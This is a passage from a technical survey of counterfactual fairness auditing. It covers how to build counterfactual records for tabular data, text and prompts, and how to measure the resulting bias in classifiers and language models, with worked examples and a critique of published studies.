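This hidden correlation is between two features, so it can exist even if race is exogenous, and it has different consequences. Suppose race adds 1 to grades and 0.3 directly to test scores, and each point in grades adds 0.5 to test scores. The total effect of race on test scores is $0.3 + 1 \times 0.5 = 0.8$. If a hidden factor such as family support makes students with unexpectedly good grades score 0.2 higher per point, a regression will give grades a weight of 0.7 and race a weight of 0.1. The total is still $0.1 + 1 \times 0.7 = 0.8$, but the direct effect appears to be 0.1 instead of 0.3. In this linear case, only the split between direct and indirect effects is wrong. With the non-linear equations that Kilbertus and colleagues allow, the total can also be wrong. They found that even with strong confounding, their predictors lost less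 fairness than standard predictors, including those that left out the protected attribute.

*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) also notes that several earlier fairness analyses allowed a hidden factor to affect the protected attribute, whereas it considers a different kind of confounding for Berkeley. For example, academic preparation might affect both an applicant's choice of department and the chance of admission without affecting the applicant's sex. A report of a sensitivity analysis should therefore state which variables the hidden factor is assumed to affect, and how strongly.

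More recent methods usually report a range of possible values for the effect. *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks* (2026) describes a general framework in which a parameter $\Gamma$ limits the confounding. If the limit allows none, the data determine a single value, and allowing more confounding widens the range. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) applies the idea to a fairness audit with a compliance threshold of 0.05. Even at the strongest confounding tested, 1.5 on the paper's scale, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval was about 0.21, so the system failed at every setting. How robust this result is depends on how strong confounding of 1.5 would be in practice, which is easier to judge if auditors compare it with the strength of a confounder they have measured.

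Auditors can also avoid choosing a limit. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) calculates bounds on the unfairness across every distribution of the hidden factors, and every set of equations, that could have produced the observed data. The paper applies this to race, recorded as Black or not, and the risk scores that the commercial tool COMPAS gave defendants. It warns that different definitions of counterfactual fairness can lead to different conclusions about the same scores. Such bounds are especially useful for COMPAS because its developer has not published the program, so outside auditors cannot edit a defendant's record and recompute the score.

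## Making counterfactual records for tabular data

An auditor needs counterfactual records as well as the ability to query the classifier. Researchers use four main procedures to make these records from tabular data, and the procedures can produce quite different records for the same person.

| Procedure | What the auditor supplies | What the new record looks like | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
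| Change one column | The record | The same except for the attribute | An unrealistic person |
| Fit a structural causal model | The record, a causal diagram, a form for the equations, and data | New values for every feature that the attribute affects | Wrong arrows or equations, impossible values |
| Match groups by optimal transport | Records from both groups and a measure of distance | Someone in a similar position in the other group | Treating every difference between groups as an effect of the attribute |
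| Ask a language model | The record, the permitted values and instructions | New values wherever the model thinks the attribute matters | Changes that follow no stated rule |

### Changing one column

The simplest procedure is to copy the record, enter the new value and change nothing else. It requires no estimation and gives the attribute's direct effect. But one attribute may occupy several columns. In *FlipTest*, Black, Yeom and Fredrikson (2019) trained a model on law students' records that had one column for being Black and another for being White. Changing only one of these would produce a record of a student who is both or neither. In the Adult census data, changing the sex in a married man's record can produce a woman whose family role is still "husband".

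Even a complete change can produce an unlikely person. De Lara and colleagues give the example of a man who supposes he would be 190 cm tall and weigh 85 kg as a woman. Few training records describe such women, so the classifier's prediction for one may be erratic. The difference in predictions would then reflect both sex and an unfamiliar combination of features. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) points to the same weakness in credit data, where postcode and employment sector are associated with protected attributes. Its alternative is to compare real borrowers from different groups whose finances are similar. This avoids unrealistic records, but the paper does not claim that the comparison is causal.

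*TabChange* (Dahal, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for whether changing one column is enough. The test calculates the mutual information between the attribute and the other features, which measures how much one reveals about the other. If it is below a threshold, the software changes only the attribute. If it is above, an encoder network compresses the record into a code. A second network is trained to predict the attribute from that code, while the encoder is trained to make the prediction fail. A decoder then rebuilds the record from the code and the new value of the attribute.

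Dahal and colleagues scored their software by the share of records that looked natural and were closer to the originals than the records from competing methods. It did better than two other kinds of generative model in 8 of 11 tests with one attribute and 3 of 4 with several. But a record can be natural and close to the original without being the right counterfactual. In the lending example, religion and region are strongly associated, so the software might also change an applicant's region when it changed their religion, although religion does not determine where people come from.

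### Recomputing features from a causal model

A structural causal model avoids that mistake if its diagram is right. The auditor proceeds as follows.

1. Draw a diagram of which features affect which others.
2. Choose a form for the equations, such as linear, and estimate them by regressing each feature on its causes.
3. Calculate the counterfactual record as in Bob's case, recomputing the features that the attribute affects in order, starting with those closest to it in the diagram.

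De Lara and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model of the law students' records. Let $S$ be 0 for Black students and 1 for White students, $X_1$ the admission test score and $X_2$ the grade average before law school:

$$X_1 = b_1 + w_1 S + U_1, \qquad X_2 = b_2 + w_2 S + U_2$$

Changing $S$ from 0 to 1 adds $w_1$ to the student's test score and $w_2$ to their grades, while the background factors $U_1$ and $U_2$ stay the same. Every Black student therefore gets the same two increases, and the auditor does not need to know how the background factors are distributed.

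The upper limit for grades is 4.0, but the equation doesn't enforce it. De Lara and colleagues found that some counterfactual students exceeded the limit. If $w_2$ were 0.3, a student with an average of 3.9 would end up with 4.2, and the classifier would be scoring an impossible record. Capping the result at 4.0 makes the record possible but shrinks this student's increase from 0.3 to 0.1, which may understate the effect of race on the best students. An auditor should at least count the records that fall outside the permitted range.

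The diagram is usually harder to get right than the equations. Valério and colleagues note that ten variables allow about $4.2 \times 10^{18}$ diagrams without loops. Causal discovery algorithms search for diagrams that fit the data, but often cannot determine the direction of every arrow. Suppose $A$, $B$ and $C$ are all correlated, but $A$ and $C$ are independent among people with the same value of $B$. Three diagrams imply this pattern: $A \to B \to C$, $A \leftarrow B \leftarrow C$ and $A \leftarrow B \to C$. Changing $A$ alters both other variables if the first diagram is correct, and neither if either of the other two is.

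Zuo and colleagues give a method for sorting features into three groups: those downstream of the attribute in every diagram that remains possible, those downstream in none, and those downstream in only some. An auditor could use this to decide where more knowledge is needed. For a feature in the third group, the auditor can produce one record in which it changes and another in which it does not, and see whether the prediction differs.

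### Matching the groups by optimal transport

Optimal transport needs no diagram. It looks for a mapping $T$ that turns the records of one group into records distributed like those of the other, while changing people as little as possible:

$$\min_T \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c\big(x_i, T(x_i)\big)$$

Here $c$ is the cost of turning one record into another, for example the squared distance between them. With a single feature and a cost of this kind, the best mapping keeps everyone's rank, so a woman at the 30th percentile among women becomes a man at the 30th percentile among men. If the feature is normally distributed in both groups, with means $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ and standard deviations $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_1$, the mapping is

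$$T(x) = \mu_1 + \frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_0}(x - \mu_0)$$

Suppose women in a workforce have an average of 8 years' experience with a standard deviation of 3, and men have an average of 10 with a standard deviation of 4. A woman with 11 years is one standard deviation above the women's average, so her male counterpart has 14 years, one standard deviation above the men's average. A linear causal model would add the same 2 years for every woman, so her counterpart would have 13.

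With several features, the mapping has to reproduce how they go together. De Lara and colleagues estimated a mapping from the heights and weights of 247 men and 260 women. It turned a man of 190 cm and 80 kg into a woman of 177 cm and 59 kg. She is still tall, but her height and weight are a more typical combination for a woman. Keeping the percentile of each measurement separately would have produced some pairs of height and weight that were unrepresentative of women.

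With the standard method for exact matching that De Lara and colleagues describe, doubling the size of both groups multiplies the computation by slightly more than eight. Exact matching also covers only the people in the sample. Black and colleagues found that if they kept one person and redrew everyone else, that person's counterpart could change drastically.

They therefore trained a neural network, $G$, to approximate the mapping. The network minimises

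$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i D\big(G(x_i)\big) + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_i c\big(x_i, G(x_i)\big)$$

where $D$ is another network's score for how little the output resembles a real record from the other group, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily to penalise large changes. To see how many switches the approximation would produce by itself, Black and colleagues mapped a distribution to itself, using a classifier complex enough to amplify any errors. The classifier's decision changed from positive to negative for 167 people and from negative to positive for 148. They put each figure at about 3% of the data.

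Black and colleagues used the method to find a bias they had deliberately built into a classifier. The classifier used Chicago arrest records to rate people as high or low risk for involvement in a shooting, based only on their age and number of drug arrests. Because race was not an input, changing a race column would have had no effect. But when the researchers mapped Black people to White counterparts, 1,290 of the 3,683 rated high risk became low risk, while only 4 of the 37,877 rated low risk became high risk. Among the 1,290, the feature that changed most was the number of drug arrests, which the researchers had made the classifier rely on too heavily.

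Another test used invented applicants and a hiring model whose only inputs were work experience and hair length. The model hired 30% of women and 27% of men. Yet of 10,000 women, 1,215 were hired although their male counterparts were not, and 715 were rejected although their counterparts were hired. Those 715 tended to have shorter hair than average, because the model used long hair as a sign that an applicant was female and favoured it to even out the hiring rates. If the mapping from women to male counterparts were exact, the difference between 1,215 and 715 would equal the difference in hiring, about 300 women. It is 500, so some of these changes in decision come from the network's approximation of the mapping.

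Transport can't distinguish group differences that the attribute caused from other group differences. In another invented example from Black and colleagues, members of one group have more previous arrests, and the mapping pairs people in that group who have two to four arrests with people in the other group who have one. This may be a reasonable comparison if the police arrest one group more readily. Black and colleagues accept that if arrests are a strong indicator of reoffending, it makes more sense to compare people with similar numbers of arrests.

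The result can also depend on units. For the law students, Black and colleagues left test scores and grades on their original scales. Test scores cover a much wider range, so a difference in scores counted for more than a difference in grades when the network matched similar students. An auditor can rescale the features and repeat the matching to see whether the result changes. If the attribute has more than two values, each pair of values needs its own mapping, which means 15 mappings for six racial categories.

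### When transport and causal models agree

De Lara and colleagues prove that optimal transport, with squared distance as the cost, gives the same counterfactuals as a causal model under these conditions:

- the diagram has no loops, and the attribute is exogenous, so that nothing else explains the differences between groups;
- each person's record determines their background factors exactly;
- the features are continuous and have finite variance;
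- the causal model's mapping from factual to counterfactual records is the gradient of a convex function.

With one feature, the last condition means that people stay in the same order when the attribute changes. It is harder to check with several features, but shifting everyone's features by the same amounts always satisfies it. Any linear model with additive background factors and an exogenous attribute therefore qualifies, provided the features are continuous. In the work experience example, the two procedures gave different results (14 years and 13) because experience was more spread out among men, which no such linear model allows.

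A small change to the equations can make the causal model and optimal transport produce different counterfactuals. Let $X_1 = U_1$ and $X_2 = S X_1^2 + U_2$. For a person with $X_1 = 2$ and $X_2 = 1$, changing $S$ from 0 to 1 raises $X_2$ to 5 and leaves $X_1$ at 2. The attribute never affects $X_1$ in this model, but optimal transport would change $X_1$ for at least some people, because it can match the groups with less total movement by changing both features.

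Black and colleagues compared their transport mapping with the causal model from the original paper on counterfactual fairness, and the two gave similar results on the law students' records. Changing Black applicants to White switched 811 predictions from the bottom half of the class to the top half under the causal model, and 835 under transport. The two sets of applicants differed somewhat, since those switched under transport tended to have higher grades and test scores.

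*Sequential Conditional Transport on Probabilistic Graphs for Interpretable Counterfactual Fairness* (Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and Gallic, 2024) combines the two approaches. It assumes a causal diagram and transports one feature at a time, keeping each feature's rank among people with the same values of its causes. For example, a Black student's grades change to the grades at the same rank among White students. The test score then keeps its rank among students with similar grades. These conditional ranks become harder to estimate as the number of causes increases.

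Fernandes Machado and colleagues also tried this on the law students, with a classifier that predicted whether first-year grades would be above the median. The table gives the average change in predicted probability when Black students' race was changed to White.

| Procedure | Classifier that uses race | Classifier without race |
|---|---|---|
| Causal model with ranks (Fairadapt) | 0.381 | 0.192 |
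| Optimal transport | 0.373 | 0.182 |
| Transport along the diagram | 0.372 | 0.182 |

This agreement suggests that the calculations are correct, but it doesn't test the assumption that all of these procedures share, which is that the difference between Black and White students is an effect of race. If a confounder explains part of that difference, they will all be wrong in the same way.

The diagram had a larger influence in a simulated example. One person had a score of 18.2%, which became 61.4% if the first of two features affected the second, and 56.3% if the second affected the first. Under the first diagram, changing only the group lowered the score by 10.7 percentage points, changing the first feature raised it by 15.6, and changing the second raised it by 38.2. An auditor who changed one column would have concluded that this person would lose from being in the other group, whereas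 the full counterfactual shows a gain of 43 points. (The classifier's printed formula adds a bonus for the other group, but these figures match a formula that subtracts it.)

### Asking a language model to revise the record

The newest of the four procedures relies on what a language model has learned about the world. Anderson and colleagues used the following version.

1. Give the model the person's record, the permitted values for each column and the new value of race.
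2. Ask what the record would have looked like, telling the model to change only features that race could plausibly affect and to avoid stereotypes.
3. Check that every value in the answer is permitted, and ask for corrections up to five times.
4. Discard the case if there is still no valid answer.

They ran Llama 3, a small model with 8 billion parameters, on their own computer so that patients' records would not go to an outside company.

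This is convenient when nobody can supply a diagram, and the permitted values rule out errors such as a grade average of 4.2. But the auditor has no equations to examine, and the model may revise similar records in different ways. The instructions also conflict, so the model may leave out real effects of race to avoid stereotypes, or add false effects based on them.

*CounterBench* (2025) tested language models on formal questions about counterfactuals, and most did no better than guessing without special instructions. Of the errors it analysed for one prompting method, 86% came from the reasoning after the model had read the question, not from misreading the causal relationships. Models have improved greatly since then, so an auditor should test the one they plan to use. They can give it records from a simulation with known equations and compare its answers with the correct ones. Asking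 for several revisions of each real record would also show how much the answers vary.

### Column changes and language-model records in one experiment

Anderson and colleagues compared counterfactual records generated by a language model with records made by simply changing the race column. Their classifier was TabPFN, a neural network that takes a table of labelled examples and predicts labels for other records without further training. They applied it to the infection records of young children and to the Florida defendants' records, with race reduced to two values in each.

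The language model produced 398 counterfactual records for the children and 3,696 for the defendants. To remove implausible ones, the researchers used an algorithm called LiNGAM to learn a causal graph from each dataset, then discarded any record that broke one of the learned relationships. This left 271 pairs of factual and counterfactual records for the children (68%) and 2,853 for the defendants (77%). The remaining records are consistent with the learned graph, but the graph may be wrong. LiNGAM assumes linear relationships and no hidden confounders, and a linear equation poorly describes the infection data, where every predictor has just two values.

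They used the pairs to reduce the classifier's response to race. For each pair, they recorded the network's activity at layer 10 of 12 for both records and took the difference as the direction in which the network represents race. They then added a multiple of this direction, which they call a steering vector, to the activity while the classifier made its predictions. The table gives the changes at the strength they selected, with 95% confidence intervals.

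| Source of the steering vector | Tested on | Change in the effect of race | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column changes, infections | Infections | −0.154 (−0.160 to −0.148) | −0.055 (−0.086 to −0.023) |
| Column changes, infections | Defendants | −0.089 (−0.093 to −0.085) | −0.043 (−0.054 to −0.032) |
| Column changes, defendants | Infections | −0.125 (−0.156 to −0.097) | −0.010 (−0.040 to 0.020) |
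| Column changes, defendants | Defendants | +0.165 (0.099 to 0.230) | −0.025 (−0.110 to 0.060) |
| Language model, infections | Infections | −0.021 (−0.025 to −0.017) | 0 |
| Language model, infections | Defendants | −0.018 (−0.021 to −0.016) | −0.020 (−0.032 to −0.007) |
| Language model, defendants | Infections | −0.088 (−0.104 to −0.074) | 0 |
| Language model, defendants | Defendants | −0.046 (−0.051 to −0.041) | −0.006 (−0.015 to 0.003) |

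The effect of race fell in seven of the eight tests. Column changes reduced it more but generally also lowered accuracy more. They also produced the one failure, on the defendants' records, where the effect fell at first but rose again once the steering became too strong. Anderson and colleagues suspect this happened because the altered records kept other features that are highly correlated with race. More generally, they suggest that changing a column can create an unrealistic record, so the steering vector may partly represent the record's unfamiliarity as well as race.

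This explanation is plausible, but the experiment cannot confirm it. The two methods used different numbers of people, and only the language-model records were filtered, as the researchers acknowledge. They also appear to have tested each vector on the same kind of pairs it came from. If the language-model pairs showed a smaller effect of race before steering, there was less to remove, and a reduction of 0.021 would not be comparable with one of 0.154. A fairer test would apply both methods to the same 271 children and compare the prediction differences before any steering.

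The experiment also does not show that layer 10 holds most of the classifier's response to race. Disabling that layer reduced the effect by only 1.6%, although disabling any other layer reduced it less. Before steering, the classifier was 75.5% accurate for infections and 74.8% accurate for defendants, but these figures were measured on the training data, and accuracy may be lower on new records.

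### Allowing for uncertainty about the causal graph

An auditor who fits a causal model can repeat the audit with many causal diagrams and report how much the result varies, as Valério and colleagues do.

1. Write down what is known about the causal order, for example that income cannot affect sex.
2. Resample the training data with replacement, a technique called the bootstrap, and run a causal discovery algorithm on each sample.
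3. List every diagram that the algorithm leaves possible.
4. Fit linear equations to each diagram, and use them to make a counterfactual version of each test record.
5. Pass these records to the classifier, and calculate the mean and spread of the scores and switch rates across diagrams.

They also measure how much the diagrams disagree. If an arrow appears in a proportion $p$ of them, its entropy is

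$$H = -p \log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

This is zero if the arrow appears in all of the diagrams or none of them, and highest if it appears in half. Averaging over all the arrows and dividing by $\log 2$ gives a number between 0 and 1.

Valério and colleagues first tried the method on 1,000 simulated records with an attribute $A$ and two features, $X_1$ and $X_2$. The classifiers used only the features. The table gives the results for logistic regression under different assumptions. Its last column shows the positive switch rate when $A$ changes from 0 to 1, with the range that covers 95% of the diagrams.

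| Assumption | Diagrams | Average variance of a person's score | Positive switch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 327 | 0.0126 | 0.205 (0 to 0.600) |
| $A$ comes first in the causal order | 109 | 0.0006 | 0.579 (0.500 to 0.667) |
| Further restrictions on the order | 100 | 0.0005 | 0.576 (0.500 to 0.626) |
| $A$ does not directly affect $X_1$ | 209 | 0.0001 | 0.004 (0 to 0.067) |
| $A$ does not directly affect $X_2$ | 100 | 0.0115 | 0.184 (0 to 0.592) |

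Placing the attribute first made the scores far more stable, reducing their typical standard deviation from about 11 percentage points to 2.4. With no assumptions, some diagrams had arrows pointing into $A$, so changing $A$ affected nothing, while others gave switch rates of 0.5 or more. The average of 0.205 therefore combines two quite different results. For a random forest, the variance fell less, from 0.0277 to 0.0183.

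A narrow range can result from a wrong assumption. With the same data, placing $A$ first leads to a confident finding of discrimination, while ruling out an arrow from $A$ to $X_1$ leads to an equally confident finding of almost none. The range only shows how much the results vary across the diagrams that fit the auditor's assumptions, so the auditor needs to justify those assumptions separately.

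For the Florida defendants, Valério and colleagues assumed that race, age and sex do not affect one another and are not affected by criminal history or the current charge. These assumptions cut the number of diagrams from 1,061 to 352. The table shows the switch rates for three classifiers that do not use race as an input, again with 95% ranges.

| Classifier | Caucasian defendants who switch to "will reoffend" | African-American defendants who switch to "will not reoffend" |
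|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 42.2% (41.7 to 42.3) | 37.2% (36.7 to 37.3) |
| Gradient boosting | 28.8% (28.8 to 28.8) | 28.2% (28.2 to 28.2) |
| Logistic regression | 26.5% (24.5 to 29.1) | 39.1% (37.4 to 41.7) |

The ranges are narrow partly because they reflect only differences between diagrams and between the samples used to fit them. They don't account for the choice of the 1,230 test defendants, possible hidden confounders, or possible non-linear equations. The pooling also gives more weight to samples that leave many arrows undecided, because those samples contribute more diagrams.

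For the Adult data, the researchers audited classifiers that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 without using gender as an input. With no assumptions about causal order, the results suggested no discrimination but were very uncertain. The researchers then assumed that age, native country, race and sex come before features such as education, occupation and marital status. Under this assumption, the results suggested unfairness against women, with little uncertainty. The estimated share of men predicted to be high earners who would have lost that prediction as women rose, and its range narrowed.

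Yet the diagrams disagreed more after the researchers added these assumptions. Entropy rose from 0.50 to 0.67 overall, and from 0.65 to 0.76 for the part of the diagram downstream of gender. (They report 29 classes of diagram but only 16 diagrams in this case, which must be a mistake because every class contains at least one diagram.) For the defendants, entropy downstream of race also rose, from 0.26 to 0.33, as the ranges for the switch rates narrowed. Diagrams that differ in many arrows can produce more similar counterfactual records than diagrams that differ in only one. An auditor should therefore judge the uncertainty of the result by the spread of the switch rates, and use entropy to find the arrows that need more evidence.

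## Making counterfactual texts and prompts

A text usually has no separate field for race, sex or religion. These attributes may appear in a single word, in a name, or throughout the text in the writer's dialect and the experiences they describe. An auditor can swap the words that refer to an identity, fill a template with different identities or names, or ask a language model to rewrite the whole text. All three methods can change more than the attribute, so the auditor has to make sure that any other changes don't affect the result.

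### Swapping identity words

A word swap replaces one identity word with another and leaves the rest of the text unchanged. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) used swaps in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* to test classifiers that predict whether an online comment is toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to make people leave a discussion. One classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 0.98 probability of being toxic. Replacing "gay" with "Muslim" lowered the probability to 0.46, with "Jewish" to 0.28, with "Christian" to 0.04 and with "straight" to 0.02.

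Their measure is the mean absolute difference, extended to many values of the attribute. If $\Phi(x)$ is the set of all versions of a comment $x$ that swaps can produce, then

$$\text{gap}(x) = \frac{1}{|\Phi(x)|}\sum_{x' \in \Phi(x)} |f(x) - f(x')|$$

With only these five sentences, the gap for "Some people are gay" would be $(0.52 + 0.70 + 0.94 + 0.96)/4 = 0.78$. Garg and colleagues averaged the gap over comments that contained one of 35 identity terms, and found 0.140 for non-toxic comments and 0.241 for toxic ones. They used only comments of up to ten tokens (words or parts of words), because swaps in short texts are more likely to make sense.

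In longer texts, swaps often produce errors. "A straight answer" becomes "a gay answer", and "her" may need to become "him" or "his", depending on the sentence. If "Christians go to church" is changed to be about Jews, "church" should also become "temple" to sound natural. *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (2022) extends the method to texts with several identity words, where changing only one could leave a contradiction. Even a grammatical swap changes only who the comment is about, so any spelling or dialect that suggests the writer belongs to a particular group remains.

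Some pairs should not get the same prediction. "That's so gay" is a common insult and "That's so straight" is not, so an accurate classifier should treat them differently. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric. They concentrated on non-toxic comments, where they expected fewer asymmetric pairs, but they point out that a harmless comment about "black power" may become toxic when the phrase is changed to "white power". The gap of 0.241 for toxic comments therefore includes some differences that a good classifier should show.

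Removing those differences can make a classifier miss more toxic comments. When the researchers trained a classifier to give similar scores to swapped versions, the gap for non-toxic comments fell to 0.002. But the new classifier missed 83 toxic comments that the original had caught, and caught only 20 that the original had missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 had an asymmetric counterpart.

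The result also depends on which words the test uses. Another classifier replaced every identity word on a list with the same marker, which guaranteed a gap of zero for those words. For 12 words outside the list, its gap was 0.090, almost the same as the original classifier's 0.091. An auditor should therefore include words that the developers did not use in training.

In *BELIEFSIM*, Borah, Khan and colleagues (2026) found another way to choose pairs that should get the same answer. They asked language models to predict whether a person of a given age, sex, education or place of residence would believe a news claim. For one test, they selected claims that the groups had judged the same way, so demographic details could not help predict the answers. A model that changed its prediction when the description changed was therefore probably relying on a stereotype. This method requires human answers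 from each group, which few auditors will have.

### Filling in a template

Auditors can avoid many awkward swaps by writing new text with gaps for the attribute. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, had a language model write templates for 96 kinds of decision and kept 70 after checking them by hand. The decisions included loans, job offers, visas and rental applications. Each template described a person and ended with a yes-or-no question, worded so that "yes" was the favourable answer.

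One template is a question about whether a firm should offer a job to an accountant with a degree from a top university, glowing references and only a few years' experience. The researchers filled the gaps in each template with every combination of nine ages from 20 to 100, five races and three genders, which gave 135 versions per template and 9,450 prompts in total. The qualifications stayed the same in every version, and the pronouns changed to match the gender.

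Changing a person's age can change what their qualifications imply. A few years' experience is ordinary for an accountant of 30, but at 60 it suggests a late change of career, and at 100 the description is hardly believable. Tamkin and colleagues removed templates about children because they would have produced phrases such as "a 90-year-old child", but no set of ages from 20 to 100 will suit every job. A lower score for an older applicant may therefore be partly a response to an unusual life history. Changing race or gender causes less trouble in this template because it doesn't make the description implausible.

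### Reading a yes-or-no probability

A language model writes one token at a time and gives a probability to every token that could come next. If the prompt asks for a one-word answer, an auditor can read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" at the point where the answer begins. Tamkin and colleagues combined them as

$$p = \frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{yes}) + p(\text{no})}$$

If "yes" has a probability of 0.60 and "no" has 0.20, then $p = 0.75$. The other 0.20 belongs to different answers, such as "It depends" or a refusal, which the formula leaves out. If changing the person's race lowered the two probabilities to 0.45 and 0.15, $p$ would still be 0.75, even though the model would give other answers twice as often. The auditor should check that the two probabilities add up to nearly 1 in both versions. In Tamkin and colleagues' prompts, the average sum was above 0.99. "Yes" and "yes" are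 usually separate tokens, so the auditor should first add their probabilities together.

Tamkin and colleagues converted $p$ to log-odds and compared each group with a 60-year-old white man. They tested Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023. The model favoured women, non-binary people and all the non-white groups, and it disadvantaged people over 60. Telling the model that discrimination was illegal, or asking it to consider how to avoid discrimination before deciding, removed most of the differences.

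The method is harder to apply to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. By the end of the reasoning the answer may be almost certain, so the probability of "yes" at that point describes only one line of reasoning, $r$. The overall probability is an average over all the reasoning the model might have produced:

$$P(\text{yes}) = \sum_r P(r)\,P(\text{yes} \mid r)$$

No one can list every $r$, but the auditor can run the prompt many times and average the results. The same approach works when a company's interface returns only text. If a model answers "yes" 14 times out of 20 for the factual version and 11 times out of 20 for the counterfactual one, the estimated probabilities are 0.70 and 0.55, and the prediction difference is −0.15. These estimates are noisy, so they can differ even if the attribute has no effect.

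Some auditors avoid the noise by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are, until the model always gives its most likely answer. In this example, the answer to both versions would be "yes", so the audit would miss the fall of 15 percentage points. Unless the company also runs the model at that setting, it's better to keep the randomness and take more samples.

Another option is to ask the model how confident it is. The stated confidence usually refers to whichever answer the model gave. If the answer changes from "yes, 90% confident" to "no, 90% confident", the difference in confidence is zero even though the decision has reversed. Expressed as confidence in "yes", the two answers are 90% and 10%, a difference of 80 points. Even then, a stated confidence of 90% does not mean that the model would answer "yes" in 90% of repeated runs.

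### What a name suggests

Real applications rarely state the applicant's race, but they nearly always include a name. Tamkin and colleagues made a second set of prompts that used a name to indicate race and gender but still gave the age as a number. The advantages for non-white and non-binary people were much smaller than when the prompt stated the identity, and the advantage for Black people was no longer statistically significant.

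A name may change a prediction less than an explicit mention of race for at least two reasons. The name may be a weaker signal. If stating an applicant's race changed a prediction by 0.10, and a name made that race only 60 percentage points more likely, we might expect the name to change the prediction by about 0.06. Alternatively, an explicit mention of race may lead the model to compensate for discrimination, while a name does not. We can't distinguish these explanations with the two sets of prompts alone, so it would help to ask the model separately which race, sex, age and social class it associates with each name.

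Names also differ in ways unrelated to the attribute under test. They go in and out of fashion, so "Dorothy" suggests an older woman than "Madison". Some are more common in richer families and others in poorer ones. Suppose a hiring model gives the same application the following invented average probabilities under different names.

| Families in which the name is common | Names associated with White people | Names associated with Black people |
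|---|---|---|
| Higher income | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Lower income | 0.62 | 0.60 |

An auditor who compared White names from the first row with Black names from the second would find a difference of 0.10. Within each row, the difference is only 0.02, and the other 0.08 comes from social class. Both figures correctly describe how the model responds to those names, but presenting 0.10 as the response to race at a given level of income would be misleading.

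The remedy is to use many names for each group, match the groups on how their names are associated with age and class, and report how much the result varies from name to name. Stating the person's age, as Tamkin and colleagues did, removes some of the ambiguity, but it can create unusual combinations, such as a 20-year-old called Dorothy.

### Names and cultural cues in real conversations

Later auditors tested models on real documents instead of generated ones. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* used 3,000 transcripts of customer calls. Eighteen language models graded the staff on yes-or-no questions, such as whether they greeted the customer, and gave a confidence score from 0 to 100. Employers use such grades in decisions about pay and promotion.

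For ethnicity and religion, the researchers made two kinds of counterfactual transcript. One changed only the staff member's name. The other also added cultural cues, such as a few words of Spanish or "Inshallah". Claude 4 Sonnet checked whether each new transcript kept its meaning, and rejected 20% of those for ethnicity and religion and at most 5% of those for other changes. The table gives the switch rate, averaged over the 18 models.

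| What changed | Switch rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the same prompt repeated) | 3.80% |
| Ethnicity, name only | 6.02% |
| Ethnicity, name and cultural cues | 9.71% |
| Religion, name only | 6.25% |
| Religion, name and cultural cues | 9.24% |
| Gender, name and pronouns | 6.78% |
| Record of past performance | 9.00% |
| Notes from earlier coaching | 16.44% |

The mean absolute difference in confidence followed the same pattern. It was 4.65 points when only the name indicated ethnicity and 10.34 points with cultural cues.

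The researchers conclude that models have learned to ignore names but are still biased against cultural markers. They may be right, but a model might also grade a partly Spanish greeting differently whoever said it, simply because the wording is different. Adding the same Spanish words to calls by staff with names from other ethnic groups would test this. If the grades changed just as much, the models would be responding to the mixture of languages and not to the ethnicity it suggests. These averages also do not show which staff would get worse grades.

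Repeating a prompt unchanged, as shown in the first row of the table, changed the answer 3.80% of the time, so more than half of the switch rate for names could be noise. Individual models varied widely. Claude 4 Sonnet had the lowest overall switch rate, 5.41%, compared with 1.33% for repeated prompts. Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-R1 had similar overall rates, between 10% and 11%, but Haiku never changed its answer to a repeated prompt, while DeepSeek-R1 did so 9% of the time. Most of Haiku's switches must therefore be responses to the edits, while most of DeepSeek-R1's could be noise.

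The researchers also added instructions about fairness to the prompts of eight models. The switch rate fell by between 1.3 and 4.2 percentage points in seven of them and rose slightly in the eighth. Tamkin and colleagues had reported a stronger effect for Claude 2.0, though they used different tasks and measures.

### Open-ended answers

When a model gives advice or explanations, its output contains no decision that could change, so auditors have to compare the texts. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Parziale, Catolino and colleagues, 2025) presents CAFFE, a framework that does this automatically. It starts from 1,508 stereotypes, each with a topic, such as emotional sensitivity, and two groups, such as gay men and straight men. GPT-4o mini writes pairs of prompts that differ only in the group. The main experiment used 54,288 pairs to test GPT-4o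 mini, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B.

A pair fails if the similarity between the two answers is below 0.9, where 1 means they are the same. Between 71% and 99% of pairs failed, depending on the model and the task. Llama 2 did worst on answering questions and sentiment analysis, and GPT-4o mini did worst on detecting toxicity.

These rates are a poor measure of discrimination. One example prompt is about how emotional sensitivity affects the lives of gay men, and its counterpart is about straight men. Good answers to the two could well differ. Even two answers to the same prompt might fall below 0.9, since language models often vary their wording.

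How the researchers chose their similarity measure adds to the doubt. They tried three measures on a sample of 10,858 pairs. For GPT-4o mini, a measure based on which words tend to occur together flagged 75% of the pairs, while one based on a neural network's representation of the text flagged at most 6.3%. They chose the word-based measure because it flagged the most pairs. Without human judgements of which pairs were unfair, we can't tell whether it was more sensitive or just stricter. An auditor could ask people to label a few hundred pairs and choose the measure that agrees with them best.

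A narrower outcome is easier to interpret. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) counted hedging expressions such as "might" and "it depends" per 100 words of career advice. They put 30 questions to GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, repeating each with eight different introductions that varied the user's age, gender and nationality, which gave 240 answers per model. Neither model refused to answer anyone. GPT-4 hedged significantly more when the user was a younger man.

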